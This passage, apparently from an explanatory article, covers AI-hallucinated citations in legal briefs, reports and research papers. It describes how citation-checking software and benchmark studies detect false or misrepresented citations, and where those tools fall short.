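1. It extracts each citation from the brief. For example, "715 F.3d 975" means page 975 in volume 715 of the third series of the Federal Reporter.
2. It looks up the citation in a database and compares the name of the case it finds there with the name in the brief.
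3. It tests whether the decision contains the quotation and supports the point for which the lawyer cites it.

The second step is largely a matter of matching citations against known ones. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free lookup service on its website, CourtListener. Hicks says the developer version checks citations against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find.

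Looking up a citation can still give the wrong result. The citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases in *Mata*, led to a different, real case, so a checker that ignored case names would have passed it. A real case may be flagged as fake because it is missing from the database. A database may also contain a fake case. Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his ruling, and UNC Law Library recounts that both Westlaw and its main competitor, Lexis, initially imported the text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days.

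Looking up the citations would not have exposed the problem with *Washington* and *Anthony*, the two cases that Howe's briefs misrepresented. Searching each source for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations. Thomson Reuters says its Quick Check tool identified all the erroneous quotations in another brief prepared with AI. But software can't catch a misrepresented ruling without determining what the court decided. A decision may describe an argument at length before rejecting it, quote the lower court's mistake, or include a dissent, so a brief's claim can closely resemble a passage in the decision and still be the opposite of the ruling.

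*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that language models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page, and explains that a passage on the same topic need not support the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) contains similarly subtle errors in a set of 3,396 test claims about court decisions. Some claims add a relevant precedent that the court never cited, and others add a plausible detail, such as the length of a criminal sentence, that the decision doesn't give. Half the claims contradict the decision, a quarter lack support and a quarter are sound. Ordinary briefs contain a much smaller share of faulty claims, so a checker's flags would be right far less often on them than on this test.

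*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested checkers on 1,300 excerpts from briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. The best reached an F1 of 68.8%. If its precision and recall were about equal, it would miss nearly a third of the errors, and nearly a third of its flags would be false. Letting the checker run its own searches in several steps greatly improved recall. Misrepresented content was the hardest error for every system to detect, and it is also the most likely to affect the outcome of a case. Checking is also difficult because public databases often lack the official page numbers that lawyers cite.

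In October 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced an open-source checker called Mellea-LRC, which covers all three steps. Two master's students built it with IBM software that makes a language model try again until its output meets rules written as ordinary code. Such rules can ensure that a verdict has the right form, but not that the model has understood the case. The team tried the tool on 26 public filings that contained false citations, and it can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement doesn't state how many of the false citations the tool caught or how many sound ones it flagged, but the team has released a test dataset that others could use to measure its accuracy.

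A citation checker can show a lawyer where to start reading, but it can't replace the reading, because the lawyer is responsible for every citation, including those the software passes. It also can't catch every kind of mistake. Hicks notes that a real, correctly described case may have been overturned, and checking for that requires a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. An AI-written brief may also concede a point that the client didn't need to give up, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

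### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers began selling AI research tools soon after *Mata*, and some promised that retrieving real cases would prevent hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. One product they tested was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters clarified that this product was separate from CoCounsel, which didn't include case law research at the time (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters*, 2024).

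Those rates describe tools from 2024 and are too old to apply to current ones. The Sixth Circuit still cited the study in *Farris* to warn lawyers that even tools from trusted providers need checking. In 2026, Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt CoCounsel that it calls "fiduciary-grade". *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the company defines this partly as making every citation traceable to a linked source. Linking helps by making checking faster, but Howe didn't follow his citations even though they were traceable too.

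Newer evidence on the underlying models is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found that the rate of hallucinated legal citations did not fall consistently. This conflicts with Charlotin's explanation for the decline in court cases, unless lawyers now use tools that search for real cases before writing. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Neither result gives the error rates of the products that law firms buy, which a firm would need to choose between them.

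### Reports and research papers

False citations also appear in published reports, which no judge will examine. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, warned that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. GPTZero benefits from such warnings, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists.

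Research papers provide better evidence of how often false citations occur, because the total number of references can be counted. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about one in 750 of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 must be higher because the audit also included earlier papers. Hallucinated citations were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career researchers.

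Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these false references. Few reviewers look up every reference, and unlike opposing lawyers, they have no client who benefits when they find a fake one. Software can easily detect references to papers that don't exist, so publishers could check every submission automatically and ask authors to explain any reference the software can't find.
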